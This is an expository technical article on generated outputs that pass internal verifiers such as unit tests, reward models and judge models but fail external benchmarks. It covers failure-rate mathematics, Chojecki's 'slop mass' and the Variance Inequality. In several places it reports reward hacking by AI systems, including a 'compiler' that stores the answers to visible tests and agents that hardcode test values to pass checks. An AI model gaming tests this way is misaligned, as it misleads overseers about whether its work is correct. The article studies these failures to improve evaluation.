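# Generated outputs that pass an internal verifier and fail an external benchmark

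## What an internal verifier and an external benchmark each measure

Many machine-learning systems produce far more outputs than they keep. A language model writes twenty versions of a program, or a design tool proposes thousands of proteins, and an automatic check decides which ones go further. The model or system that produces the outputs is the generator. The check that the system uses to score or accept them is the internal verifier, and its score is V. An external benchmark is an independent measure of quality that the system does not use for training or selection, and its score is S. This notation follows *Self-Improving AI Agents through Self-Play* (Chojecki, 2025), which treats V as a surrogate for S. The agent computes V on what it generates, while a separate battery of tasks supplies S.

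The internal verifier and the external benchmark usually agree well enough for the verifier to be useful. The failing set consists of the problematic outputs that the verifier rates highly but that fail the benchmark. The opposite error, rejecting a correct output, tends to do less harm because the generator can try again. A wrong output that the verifier accepts goes to a user or into a training set with a high score attached.

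### A coding model with visible and hidden tests

Coding is a clear example. A developer gives a coding model a specification and some unit tests, which are small programs that each run one piece of the code and check the result. The model writes a patch, revises it until it passes these visible tests, and submits it. An evaluator then runs a second set of tests that the model has never seen. The visible tests are the internal verifier, and the hidden tests are the external benchmark.

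Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, built 30 tasks, from a JSON parser to an operating-system kernel, each with visible and hidden tests. In their SQL database task, the visible tests check SELECT, JOIN and GROUP BY one at a time, and the hidden tests run queries that combine them. The specification already requires these combinations, and a reference program passes both suites, so the hidden tests add no new requirement. Every model came close to a full score on the visible tests, but the hidden scores varied widely. *SpecBench* reports the gap as the visible pass rate minus the hidden pass rate, so a program that passes all the visible tests and 60% of the hidden ones has a gap of 40 points.

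*Security Tests as Executable Specifications for LLM Code Generation* (Liang, Gan and colleagues, 2026) counts whole programs that pass visible tests but fail hidden ones. The programs had to work and also resist attack. When the prompt contained only the written requirement, 213 of 465 attempts passed every visible test, and 12 of those (5.6%) failed the hidden tests. When the prompt also included the visible tests, 389 of 465 passed them, and 73 of those (18.8%) failed the hidden tests. These percentages are top-score failure rates, the share of highly rated outputs that fail the external test. The failing mass, the share of *all* outputs that lie in the failing set, rose from 2.6% to 15.7%. Showing the tests was still worthwhile on balance, since 316 programs passed both suites, compared with 201 without them.

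### Kinds of verifier, and what people do with the score

The four common kinds of internal verifier are unit tests, reward models, judge models and proof checkers. A reward model is a neural network trained, often on human comparisons, to score outputs. A judge model is a language model instructed to grade outputs, usually against a rubric (a written list of criteria). A proof checker, such as Lean, accepts a formal proof only if every step follows from the rules. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) ranks proof checkers as the most reliable, followed by tests, then learned judges and reward models, and finally a model's own confidence. The paper reserves the word "verifier" for checks with a guarantee of soundness, but most of the literature uses it for all of these.

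Different kinds of verifier also tend to err in different directions. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveyed 58 studies and found that programs which compare a final answer with an answer key mostly err by rejecting right answers, for instance when "0.5" does not match "1/2". Unit tests tend to accept wrong programs, because they cover only some inputs. Judge models also tend to accept wrong answers. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, one rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of right answers and accepted no wrong ones, while a language model used as the checker accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of right ones. There are exceptions, such as one reward model in the survey that accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of right ones.

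*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) classes proof checkers as oracles, meaning verifiers that never accept a wrong output. That holds for the formal statement. As Gupta and Joshi point out, Lean certifies that a proof establishes the statement it was given, but cannot check whether that statement captures the intended problem, so a valid proof of a badly translated theorem can be useless.

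People use weak verifiers mostly because good ones are slow or expensive. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026) compares about 150 verifiers for robots and finds that the cheaper, earlier and more frequent a verdict is, the less a high score reveals about the task. *Valid Stopping in Adaptive Generator-Verifier Loops* (Hegazy, Jordan and Dieuleveut, 2026) uses a protein-design benchmark with the same tradeoff. A fast structure predictor, ESMFold, screens the candidates, and AlphaFold 3, which takes more compute, supplies the labels used to judge them.

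People use a verifier's score in three ways. The first is filtering, which drops the outputs that fail, often to build a training set. The second is selection, when the system has to give one answer. In best-of-n, it generates n outputs and submits the one with the highest score; in resampling, it keeps generating until an output passes a pass-or-fail check. The third is as a reward in reinforcement learning. The generator produces several outputs for each task, the verifier scores them, and the training procedure adjusts the generator to make outputs like the high-scoring ones more likely.

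These uses optimize against the verifier to different degrees. A filter checks each output as it is generated, whereas best-of-n picks the highest-scoring of n outputs. Reinforcement learning changes the generator, so later outputs may be very different from those used to measure the verifier's errors. Some systems also search over the agent's own code. Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues describe coding agents that edit their own code, run a test suite, keep whichever version passes more tests, and repeat.

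### A two-by-two table

Suppose the coding model writes 1,000 patches and 300 of them are right. The visible tests accept 90% of the right patches and 10% of the wrong ones. For now, assume the hidden tests are perfect, so that a patch passes the external test exactly when it is right.

| | Right | Wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier accepts | 270 | 70 | 340 |
| Verifier rejects | 30 | 630 | 660 |
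| Total | 300 | 700 | 1,000 |

The 70 wrong patches in the top row are false acceptances and make up the failing set. The 30 right patches in the row below are false rejections. The verifier classifies 270 + 630 = 900 of the 1,000 patches correctly, so it is 90% accurate. The failing mass is 70 out of 1,000, or 7%. But a user sees only the 340 patches that passed, and 70 of those are wrong, so the top-score failure rate is 20.6%.

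Accuracy hides this because most of the verifier's correct verdicts are rejections. The 630 wrong patches that it turned away count towards its accuracy and are of no use to somebody who has just received an accepted one. In general, let *p* be the share of outputs that are right, *τ* the share of right outputs that the verifier accepts, and *f* the share of wrong outputs that it accepts. Then

$$\text{top-score failure rate} = \frac{(1-p)\,f}{p\,\tau + (1-p)\,f}.$$

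If the tasks get harder while *τ* and *f* stay the same, a larger share of the patches the verifier accepts will be wrong. When only 100 of the 1,000 patches are right, it accepts 90 right ones and 90 wrong ones, so half of the accepted patches fail. When only 20 are right, it accepts 18 right ones and 98 wrong ones, and the failure rate is 84.5%. The verifier's accuracy stays at 90%. *Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction* (2026) describes the extreme case, in which a classifier can reach 99% accuracy on a rare class without detecting any instance of it.

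Each acceptance multiplies the odds that an output is right by *τ*/*f*, which is 9 in the example. Real verifiers can do much worse. *HALLMARK* (2026) tested language models that look for bad references in papers, where the rare class is the bad reference and the relevant verdict is a flag. With 2% of references bad, only 4.0% of the flags that GPT-5.1 raised were correct, so a flag roughly doubled the odds that a reference was bad.

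*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) shows that the chance of submitting a correct answer is the chance that the verifier accepts at least one output, times the share of accepted outputs that are correct. Resampling raises only the first factor. If every task is as hard as the average one here, the chance of getting an accepted, correct patch is 27% with one attempt and 78% with ten, and no number of attempts raises it above 79.4%.

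The example makes real verifiers look better than they often are in two ways. First, its verifier errs equally often on right and wrong outputs, but real ones often don't. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), where models checked their own answers to questions about medical images, the odds of a mistaken verdict were 56 times higher when the answer was wrong. Second, the example treats *f* as a fixed property of the verifier, but *f* also depends on the generator. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, Iyengar found that the standard tests accept 1.5% of the wrong programs from Vicuna-7B, a small model from 2023, and 31% of those from GPT-4o. Stroebl and colleagues found that programs that pass those tests are more likely to be wrong when a weaker model wrote them. Both findings can be true because a stronger model writes so few wrong programs that they make up a smaller share of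 what passes, even though each one is more likely to pass.

Tests that an agent chooses or writes for itself can be weaker still. In *FeatureArc* (2026), coding agents added features to a program in stages, and 73.8% of stages ended with the agent's own test passing. Only 52.7% of those stages passed the hidden tests, against 50.4% of all stages. The agents' tests therefore passed about 77% of the right stages and about 70% of the wrong ones, so a pass gave almost no information about whether a stage was right. Choosing relevant tests helps somewhat. *Done, But Still Working* (2026) examined runs in which the agent used the same file or module that holds the hidden tests, and 28% of the patches that passed there still failed the hidden tests.

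### Errors in the verifier and changes in the system

The table counts errors without distinguishing their kinds, but different kinds need different fixes. A chance error might not happen again. For example, a judge model that passes a wrong answer on one call may reject it on the next, so a majority vote over several calls helps. A blind spot is a kind of error that a verifier misses every time. If no visible test combines JOIN with GROUP BY, rerunning the suite will never catch a patch that breaks only on that combination.

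*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes random from systematic verifier errors. An error is random if its probability depends only on whether the output is correct, and systematic if it also depends on other features of the task or output. Random error rates stay constant as the generator trains, but systematic error rates can change because the generator may learn to trigger or avoid the errors. In one of the paper's experiments, training collapsed even though the false acceptance rate started very low. A single error rate measured before training is therefore a poor guide to how training will go.

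Judge models often have the same blind spots. Iyengar found that a third of 11,015 wrong answers to MATH-500 got past at least six of eight judges. If the judges had erred independently at their average rate of about 51%, only about 15% would have done so. Taking a majority vote over nine calls slightly raised the acceptance of wrong answers on MATH-500, but cut it by a quarter on GPQA, a set of hard science questions. The mix of chance error and blind spots therefore varies by subject.

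The other two terms describe what happens to a whole system as it raises V. Verifier overfitting is a gain in V, from selection or training, that does not carry over to S. Gupta and Joshi cite a case in which training on leaky unit tests raised the training reward by 8.37 points but left accuracy on held-out problems almost unchanged. Reward hacking is a change in the generator that raises V while lowering S, though many writers use the term for any exploit of a scoring rule.

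Loose use of the term "reward hacking" causes confusion. Zhao and colleagues apply it to the entire gap between results on visible and hidden tests. Some of that gap clearly is reward hacking, such as a 2,900-line "compiler" that stored the answers to the visible tests in a table. But Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Countdown-Code*, object that an ordinary bug can also produce a program that passes visible tests and fails hidden ones. They count a program as a hack only if a second model reads the code and finds copied test values or hardcoded answers. Their caution seems right, because the gap shows that the visible tests overrated the program, but explaining why takes other evidence.

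### What makes a test external

A test is external if nobody has used it for training, selection or tuning, and if it does not share the verifier's errors. To meet the first condition, Liang and colleagues ran the hidden tests once, after the model had stopped, and scanned the prompts for leaks. Stroebl and colleagues point out that if they had used HumanEval's standard tests both to pick programs and to grade them, they would have missed the failures they found, because every program that passed the verifier would also have passed the benchmark.

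Keeping the test secret does not prevent shared errors. Two suites by the same author may omit the same case, and a judge built from the generator's own weights is likely to share its biases, as Chen and colleagues warn. Liang and colleagues addressed this by splitting their tests by type of attack, so that the hidden suite tested behaviour the visible one did not. It is less certain that the protein benchmark avoids shared errors, because ESMFold and AlphaFold 3 are both neural networks that predict structure, and a design that causes an error in one may well cause a similar error in the other.

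An external test may also measure something broader than the verifier does. *SWE-Gate* (2026) ran one test suite to check that a patch fixed the reported problem and another to check constraints from code review. Of 644 patches that passed the first suite, 221 (34.3%) failed the second, though some of those may have fixed the bug. The choice of external test can matter even more when assessing quality requires judgement. Iacob and colleagues had four automated reviewers assess papers by the same AI writer, and the acceptance rates ranged from 5% to 86%.

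External tests can also accept incorrect outputs or reject correct ones. *Scaling Agentic Verifier for Competitive Coding* (2026) describes a program that passed a benchmark's whole test suite and then failed on a newly generated input. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) reports an audit of its own hidden tests that found 28 defects, 24 of which rejected work that should have passed. All but one of the 28 had at first been blamed on the model.

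There are four main explanations for why some outputs pass the internal verifier but fail the external benchmark. The simplest is noise. The verifier's score is an imperfect measurement, so some wrong outputs get high scores by accident. The second is selection. Picking the highest-scoring of many outputs favours those the verifier has overrated, even if the generator never changes. The third is exploitation, in which training against the verifier teaches the generator to produce wrong outputs that the verifier accepts. The fourth is benchmark error, in which the external benchmark fails outputs that were right.

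## Defining and sizing the failing set with quantiles

If a verifier only accepts or rejects outputs, the ones it rates highly are the ones it accepts. But a reward model gives each output a numerical score, V, and the external benchmark may also give one, S. Defining the failing set then requires deciding how high V and how low S must be. Chojecki ranks the outputs on each score and defines "AI slop" as those in both the top portion by V and the bottom portion by S. This definition is precise and works on any scoring scale. However, the suggested threshold for calling a system bad is badly placed, and the definition needs some repairs before it can be used for measurement.

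### Chojecki's definition

Draw a task at random, let the generator produce an output, and record V and S. Then choose two shares, α and β. The upper cut-off *v*ₕᵢ is the score that a share α of the outputs reach or exceed on V. The lower cut-off *s*ₗₒ is the score that a share β of them do not exceed on S:

$$P(V \ge v_{hi}) = \alpha, \qquad P(S \le s_{lo}) = \beta.$$

An output is slop if it meets both conditions. With α = β = 0.1, it is in the top tenth by V and the bottom tenth by S. The "slop mass" is the joint probability

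$$M = P(V \ge v_{hi} \text{ and } S \le s_{lo}),$$

which is the failing mass with these particular cut-offs. Chojecki says that a system is in a "slop regime" when *M* reaches a tolerance δ, and gives 0.1 as an example.

Because both cut-offs are quantiles, the set depends only on the order of the scores. Doubling every V, for example, leaves the same outputs in it. This is convenient for reward models, whose scores have no natural unit, so a 4.2 from one model can't be compared with a 4.2 from another.

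Ranking the outputs from all tasks together suits a filter that applies one cut-off to everything the generator produces. It suits best-of-n less well, because best-of-n only compares answers to the same task. A few hard tasks can fill the bottom tenth by S, and a reward model that gives high scores to answers to one type of prompt can fill the top tenth by V with those answers. If these are the same tasks, *M* will be large even if the reward model always picks the best answer to each one. Best-of-n therefore needs ranks within each task.

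### How large the mass can be

The failing outputs belong to the top share α and also to the bottom share β, so *M* cannot exceed the smaller of the two. The two groups have to overlap only if they add up to more than all the outputs. Therefore

$$\max(0,\ \alpha + \beta - 1) \;\le\; M \;\le\; \min(\alpha, \beta).$$

If V and S are independent, so that the verifier's score is useless as a guide to quality, *M* = αβ.

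With α = β = 0.1, a useless verifier gives *M* = 0.01, and the largest possible value is 0.1, which is also the example tolerance. A system therefore enters the slop regime only if its top tenth by V is exactly its bottom tenth by S. If 90% of its top-rated outputs came from the bottom tenth, *M* would be 0.09 and the system would not qualify. At this tolerance, no system could qualify for any α below 0.1.

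Larger shares can instead put a very good verifier in the slop regime. With α = β = 0.5, a useless verifier gives *M* = 0.25. If the scores are normally distributed, a verifier whose correlation with the benchmark is 0.8 still gives *M* = 0.102, which exceeds a tolerance of δ = 0.1. This does not make the definition inconsistent, because Chojecki does not fix α or β, but a value of δ can be interpreted only when α and β are also stated.

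Chojecki also puts the definition into words, and the words describe a different quantity. They refer to a non-trivial fraction of the outputs in the verifier's top α that lie in the bottom β. That is the top-score failure rate rather than the failing mass:

$$\text{top-score failure rate} = \frac{M}{\alpha}.$$

At α = 0.1, the failure rate is ten times *M*. A tolerance of 0.1 makes much more sense for the failure rate than for *M*. With α = β = 0.1, the system would reach that tolerance at *M* = 0.01, when the top tenth by V contains as many of the worst outputs as a random tenth would.

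### Values for normally distributed scores

If V and S are jointly normal with correlation ρ, and α = β = 0.1, the cut-offs are 1.28 standard deviations above the mean of V and 1.28 below the mean of S.

| Correlation of V and S | Failing mass *M* | Top-score failure rate | Compared with a useless verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.0007 | 0.7% | 0.07 times |
| 0.3 | 0.0030 | 3.0% | 0.3 times |
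| 0 | 0.010 | 10% | 1 |
| −0.3 | 0.022 | 22% | 2.2 times |
| −0.5 | 0.032 | 32% | 3.2 times |

Even a weak positive correlation keeps most of the worst outputs out of the top tenth. At a correlation of −0.5, the verifier is harmful, since its top tenth contains three times as many of the worst outputs as a random tenth. Even then, *M* is only a third of the example tolerance. *M* reaches 0.1 only at a correlation of −1.

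The small values are also hard to measure. Of 1,000 outputs, 100 are in the top tenth by V, and at a correlation of 0.5 we expect fewer than one of those to be in the bottom tenth by S. A count of zero is therefore of little use without a confidence interval.

### Why the overall correlation can mislead

The table gives a failure rate for each correlation, which is possible only because it assumes normally distributed scores. Without that assumption, two verifiers can have the same correlation with S over all outputs but very different failure rates among the outputs they score highest.

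A verifier could put 99% of the outputs in the correct order but place the worst 1% above all the others. Its rank correlation with S would be 0.94, but with α = β = 0.1, *M* would be 0.01, the same as for a useless verifier, because the worst 1% all lie in the verifier's top tenth. Among the top 1%, the failure rate would be 100%. A rare exploit, such as a program that only stores the answers to the visible tests, could produce this pattern.

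A difference in spread can have a similar effect without any exploit. Suppose half the outputs are right, with a mean score of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. The wrong half have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2. A random right output then outscores a random wrong one 67% of the time, and V has a correlation of 0.30 with correctness. But the wrong outputs vary more, so they take over towards the top:

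| Outputs with V above | Share of all outputs | Share of these that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 38% |
| 2 | 16% | 50% |
| 3 | 4.5% | 75% |
| 4 | 1.2% | 94% |

*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) used real reward models to score 10,000 outputs for each of 2,878 problem-generator pairs. Correct outputs had a higher mean score, but incorrect outputs often had a larger variance. The paper proves that if both sets of scores are normally distributed, the highest score eventually comes from the set with the larger variance as more outputs are sampled, whatever the means. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that as a measure rises, its correlation with the true goal depends on the tail of the discrepancy between them.

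The alternative to a single correlation is a curve. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, rank the outputs for each prompt by V and define *Q*(*u*) as the average true quality at quantile *u*. If quality is simply right or wrong, *Q*(0.95) is the share of right outputs at the 95th percentile of V. The top-score failure rate then follows from the end of the curve:

$$\text{top-score failure rate} = 1 - \frac{1}{\alpha}\int_{1-\alpha}^{1} Q(u)\,du.$$

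The curve also shows which α matters for a given use. Best-of-n returns an output at quantile *u* with density *nu*ⁿ⁻¹, so when *n* is 64, nearly half of the returned outputs come from above the 99th percentile. Gui and colleagues prove that if two curves differ only in the top share *t*, the resulting accuracies under best-of-n differ by at most 1 − (1 − *t*)ⁿ. A defect in the top 1% can lower accuracy by at most about 4 percentage points with four outputs per task, but by as much as 47 points with 64. As a rule of thumb, best-of-n depends on the top 1/*n* of the curve, so the top tenth is the wrong region to measure for a system that picks from 64 outputs.

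Gui and colleagues tested 13 learned reward models on five tasks, using public data with 32 answers per prompt. In 6 of the 65 combinations, the top eighth of answers by V was less accurate than the answers as a whole. All six were on MBPP+, a set of short Python problems. The tail measure and ordinary ranking accuracy, the chance that a right answer outscores a wrong one, were about equally good at predicting where a limit on *n* would help. The tail measure reached 0.983 and ranking accuracy 0.972, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect prediction.

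*RewardBench 2* (2025) further supports overall accuracy as a reasonable way to choose between reward models. A model's average score on that benchmark had a correlation of 0.87 with its results when picking the best of 16 answers. But overall accuracy does not give the size of the failing set, and accuracy can be poor among strong answers. In *Chasing the Tail* (2025), scoring rubrics agreed with a reference judge on only 40% to 49% of pairs drawn from the high-reward region, which is the critical region for reinforcement learning according to the paper's theory.

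### Relative cut-offs and tied scores

The lower cut-off always puts a share β of the outputs at the bottom, however good they all are, and no choice of α fixes this. If every program a model writes passes between 96% and 100% of the hidden tests, any program in the bottom tenth with a high V still counts as slop. The definition can also miss wrong programs. If 70% of the programs are wrong and the verifier's top tenth consists entirely of wrong ones, the definition counts only those that are also in the bottom tenth by S.

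The cut-offs also change with the generator, because Chojecki recomputes them from the generator's current outputs. If training halved every S and raised every V without changing the order of either, *M* would stay the same, even though this would be a clear case of reward hacking.

Tied scores can also make it impossible to select an exact fraction of the outputs. In the earlier example of 1,000 patches, a cut-off on V can select the 340 that the visible tests accepted or all 1,000, but not the top 100. The hidden tests failed 700, so no cut-off selects the bottom 100 either. The two equations that set the cut-offs therefore have no solution for α = β = 0.1.

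Evaluators can adopt a convention, but the result depends on which one. If the bottom group must contain *at least* a tenth of the outputs, it contains all 700 wrong patches. If it may contain *at most* a tenth, it is empty and *M* is zero. The definition works without a convention only at α = 0.34 and β = 0.70, the shares that the two suites produce. It then gives *M* = 0.07, the same as the original count, compared with 0.238 for a useless verifier that accepted the same number of patches.

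With pass-or-fail scores, α is a result of the experiment and can change between conditions. When Liang and colleagues put the visible tests into the prompt, the failing mass rose about sixfold, partly because the verifier accepted 1.8 times as many programs and partly because the failure rate among them was 3.3 times as high. A reader could not separate these two effects from the failing mass alone.

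Graded scores can also have ties. A judge model that marks from 1 to 10 might give a 10 to a quarter of the outputs. If the system selects only a tenth of the outputs, it has to choose at random among those scored 10, so the expected failure rate is the rate for the whole quarter. For this reason, Gui and colleagues average quality over tied outputs. An evaluator could equally report the result at α = 0.25, since the judge gives every output in that quarter the same score.

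### An absolute pass mark and a conditional rate

Most of the repair is already available in Chojecki's own framework. Each task in the external battery has a pass threshold, and an output counts as a strict success if S reaches it. The definition of slop simply does not use this threshold. Write *s*\* for the pass mark and keep the quantile for V. The failing set then consists of outputs with V ≥ *v*ₕᵢ and S < *s*\*, and the rate to report is

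$$R_\alpha = P(S < s^* \mid V \ge v_{hi}).$$

The failing mass is α times this rate. A quantile is still useful for V because reward-model scores have no natural unit, whereas S usually has a meaningful pass mark, such as passing every hidden test.

The change can be large. In the next table, the scores are again normal with a correlation of 0.5, the outputs are the top tenth by V, and only the difficulty of the pass mark varies.

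| Share of all outputs that fail | Share of the top tenth that fail |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.7% |
| 50% | 16% |
| 70% | 35% |
| 90% | 68% |

The relative definition with β = 0.1 gives the first row's result in every case. A developer whose model fails 70% of the time would see 0.7% of the top-rated outputs classed as slop, even though 35% of them are wrong. The verifier is still useful in every row, since the top tenth fails less often than the outputs as a whole.

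The relative version is useful when there is no pass mark. If readers can rank a set of essays but cannot say which ones are acceptable, the bottom tenth is a reasonable stand-in for failure. All the verifiers being compared must then judge the same outputs, and the baseline for each is β, the rate a useless verifier would produce. The relative version is unsuitable for comparing two generators, or one generator before and after training.

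The best choice in other cases depends on who bears the cost of a failure:

| Use | Cut-off on V | Cut-off on S | What to report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users receive everything above a set score | That score | Pass mark | Failure rate, and the share accepted |
| Best-of-n | Roughly the top 1/*n* within each task | Pass mark | Failure rate |
| Staff must find and repair the failures that get through | The cut-off in use | Pass mark | Failing mass times the number of outputs |
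| Comparing verifiers with no pass mark | Top α of one fixed set | Bottom β of the same set | Failure rate compared with β |
| Following a generator through training | The starting cut-off | The same pass mark throughout | Failure rate, and the share above the cut-off |

The last row needs both numbers because training raises V, so more outputs clear the starting cut-off and the failing mass can grow even if the failure rate falls. A tolerance should apply to whichever quantity the table gives, and its value should depend on how much harm a failure would do. A 10% failure rate may be acceptable for draft emails but far too high for security patches.

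### The "maximum-entropy attractor"

In a remark labelled as a heuristic, Chojecki suggests why a system might drift towards slop. The remark concerns outputs that the verifier cannot separate because V is flat and close to its maximum. For unit tests, these are all the programs that pass. The paper's Variance Inequality, a condition under which training should improve the external score, requires the noise in generation and verification to be small enough. Chojecki suggests that when this condition fails, the generator spreads out over the flat region and approaches the maximum-entropy distribution there, which is the most even spread.

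Once every program a model writes passes the visible tests, those tests can't distinguish correct programs from incorrect ones. It is plausible that something else then determines which passing programs the model writes.

The second half does not follow in general. A common training objective maximizes V minus a penalty, with weight *λ*, for moving away from a reference model π₀. (The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another.) For a given task, the best distribution under this objective is

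$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\, e^{V(y)/\lambda}.$$

Where V is constant, the exponential factor is constant too, so the generator keeps the reference model's proportions and spreads out evenly only if the reference model did. An explicit entropy bonus would push towards an even spread, but Chojecki uses the penalty as the example.

The remark also doesn't show that the outputs are bad. The flat region contains both right and wrong programs, and how many of the generator's outputs there fail depends on which programs it tends to write. This is the top-score failure rate, which has to be measured. Chojecki also suggests that in the extreme case a model gives nearly identical outputs to many different inputs, which is hard to reconcile with maximum entropy unless the flat region is very narrow. The paper reports no experiments on the drift or the slop mass, so the remark is best read as a hypothesis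 about training.

### Other meanings of "slop"

Outside this framework, "slop" usually means something else. *Defective, Amplified, Contested* (Li and Banks, 2026) quotes the Cambridge Dictionary definition, which is internet content "of very low quality, especially when it is created by artificial intelligence". That definition includes a kind of S but no V. Li and Banks analysed 516 Reddit posts and comments and arrived at a definition that includes the audience's objections and the platforms that spread the material, neither of which is represented in a pair of scores.

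Kommers, Duede and colleagues (2026), in *Why Slop Matters*, doubt that any formal definition will separate slop from everything else. They instead describe a family resemblance: superficial competence, little effort compared with making the same thing without AI, and suitability for mass production. Superficial competence resembles a high V with a low S, but the other two features concern how people make and distribute the content. A carefully engineered compiler that passes its visible tests and fails the hidden ones is in the failing set, though few people would call it slop. An advertising page may well be slop, but it isn't in any failing set if no verifier has scored it.

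The closest descriptive account comes from computer security. *AI Slop and Hallucinations in Vulnerability Assessment* (2026) applies the term to automatically generated reports, patches and attack demonstrations that read fluently but contain severe factual or logical errors. Fluency takes the place of V here. It impresses readers, but the system may not have used it to select its outputs.

Other researchers have tried to measure slop directly. *Antislop* (2025) looks for words and phrases that a model uses far more often than a human baseline. This identifies a repetitive style, which a correct answer can also have. In *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text* (2025), Shaib, Chakrabarty and colleagues asked 19 experts to define slop and compiled a list of faults from their answers, including irrelevance, factual errors and poor tone. Three professional copy-editors then marked up news articles and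 answers to search queries. They barely agreed on which texts were slop. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, ranged from −0.12 to 0.11 between pairs of editors. Three language models did no better at matching the human labels, and they labeled only 3% to 8% of texts as slop, while the editors labeled about a third.

A yes-or-no judgement of "slop" would be a poor choice for the external benchmark S, because the result would depend heavily on who made the judgement. The editors agreed much more on some specific faults. On a different agreement statistic, less sensitive to how common a label is, they scored 0.75 for factual errors, compared with 0.07 to 0.21 for the overall label. An evaluator who has to rely on human judgement for S would do better to ask about a specific fault.

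Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Science or Slop?*, replace the yes-or-no judgement with counts of six patterns in scientific papers, such as citations that stand alone and results tables without a concrete example. They matched 390 AI-generated papers with human-written ones on the same problem, and the combined slop score identified the AI paper in 85.9% of pairs. When they had a language model revise papers with these patterns as explicit targets, the slop scores fell but the reasoning did not improve. The six counts had become an internal verifier once the model was revising against them, so they needed an external test.

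## The view that the gap is verifier noise

If outputs pass the verifier and fail the benchmark because of ordinary measurement error in the verifier, the remedy is to use a better verifier or to average more of its scores for each output.

The possible gains from averaging judges are large. In the earlier example with normally distributed scores, 70% of all outputs fail, V and S have a correlation of 0.5, and 35% of the outputs in the verifier's top tenth fail. If random error alone keeps the correlation this low, averaging ten judges with independent errors raises it to 0.88, and the failure rate in the top tenth drops to 4%.

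Chojecki works out a mathematical version of this view for systems that train on outputs they have scored themselves.

### The generator-verifier-updater loop

As in reinforcement learning, each pass through the loop has three steps. The generator produces a batch of outputs, the verifier scores them, and an updater adjusts the generator to favour those that scored well. Each output's weight in the update grows exponentially with its score V. Separate programs can fill the three roles, or one language model can fill them all with different prompts.

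Let *F* be the generator's average score on the external benchmark, and let *g* be the gradient of *F*, the direction in which a small change of parameters raises it fastest. An ideal update would follow *g*, but the system can only see V. Chojecki splits the actual update into four parts:

$$\hat g = a\,g + \xi_G + \xi_V + b.$$

The first part, *a g*, is the aligned signal. The coefficient *a* measures how well V tracks S. (The paper calls it a correlation, but it is a scaling factor, since doubling every V would double it.) The generation noise *ξ*_G comes from the random selection of tasks and outputs in the batch, and the verification noise *ξ*_V comes from random errors in V. The last part, *b*, is bias, a push away from the right direction that does not change with batch size.

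### Deriving the Variance Inequality

Suppose the updater takes a step of size *η*, so the parameters change by *ηĝ*. The change in *F* is then roughly a gain from moving uphill minus a loss from overshooting:

$$\Delta F \;\ge\; \eta\,\langle g, \hat g\rangle \;-\; \frac{\eta^2 L}{2}\,\lVert \hat g\rVert^2 .$$

Here *L* is a limit on the curvature of *F*, meaning how quickly the slope can change along the way.

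Now average over many possible batches. The theorem assumes that both kinds of noise average to zero and that the bias is negligible, so the uphill gain becomes *ηa*‖*g*‖². In the overshooting term the noise does not cancel, because its length is squared. If the two kinds of noise are also uncorrelated with each other, the average squared length of the update is *a*²‖*g*‖² + *σ*²_G + *σ*²_V, where the last two terms are the noise variances. The average change in *F* is therefore positive if

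$$a\,\lVert g\rVert^2 \;>\; \frac{\eta L}{2}\left(a^2\lVert g\rVert^2 + \sigma_G^2 + \sigma_V^2\right).$$

This is the Variance Inequality. The left side is the useful signal, and the right side is the harm done by a long and partly random step. The inequality is a sufficient condition, so a system that violates it may still improve.

The inequality plausibly explains why training stalls. As the generator gets better, *g* usually shrinks while the noise stays the same size, so at a fixed step size *η* the right side eventually exceeds the left. But *η* appears only on the right, so as long as *a* is positive, a small enough step satisfies the inequality at any level of noise. Within the theorem, noise can slow the system or require smaller steps, but it cannot make the intended direction wrong. Noise therefore explains a plateau in S much better than it explains a run in which V keeps rising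 while S falls.

### The case for a better verifier

Chojecki advises practitioners to "strengthen the verifier, not the generator". As the paper acknowledges, *σ*²_G and *σ*²_V enter the inequality in the same way, so it doesn't favour either. The advice rests on a practical claim that verification noise is easier to reduce, because a generator has to vary its outputs to explore.

In the limiting case, the verifier has no noise, and only curvature and generation noise limit the largest safe step. AlphaZero, which learned Go by playing against itself, scored each finished game by the rules, so *σ*²_V was essentially zero. A proof checker also has essentially no noise when checking a proof of the formal statement it is given.

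Where no such verifier exists, a system can average several judges. Chojecki proves that *k* judges reduce the verification noise to 1/*k* of a single judge's if their errors are independent, equally variable and zero on average. Chojecki adds that the largest safe step grows in proportion to *k*, but only if verification noise dominates the other terms. With *a* = 1, ‖*g*‖² = 1 and both noise variances equal to 4, the largest safe step is 0.22/*L* with one judge, 0.37/*L* with ten, and 0.40/*L* with a perfect verifier. Ten judges give most of the possible benefit here, but they increase the step by two-thirds rather than tenfold.

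### Evidence from verifier scores

In *UNISCALE*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a system that decides which model should answer a question and how much search to use. The verifier was a small process reward model, which scores each step of a solution and averages the scores. They ran 168 combinations of model and search setting three times each on 210 maths questions, which gave 105,840 scored answers.

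Right answers had a mean score of 0.88 (standard deviation 0.18), and wrong answers had a mean of 0.60 (standard deviation 0.29). A right answer outscored a wrong one about 81% of the time. Huang and colleagues conclude that the verifier's scores for wrong answers show "random diffusion" rather than systematic overrating. Replacing the 1.5-billion-parameter verifier with a 7-billion-parameter one from the same series raised the system's accuracy from 57.5% to 63.8% when the system was set to favour quality over cost.

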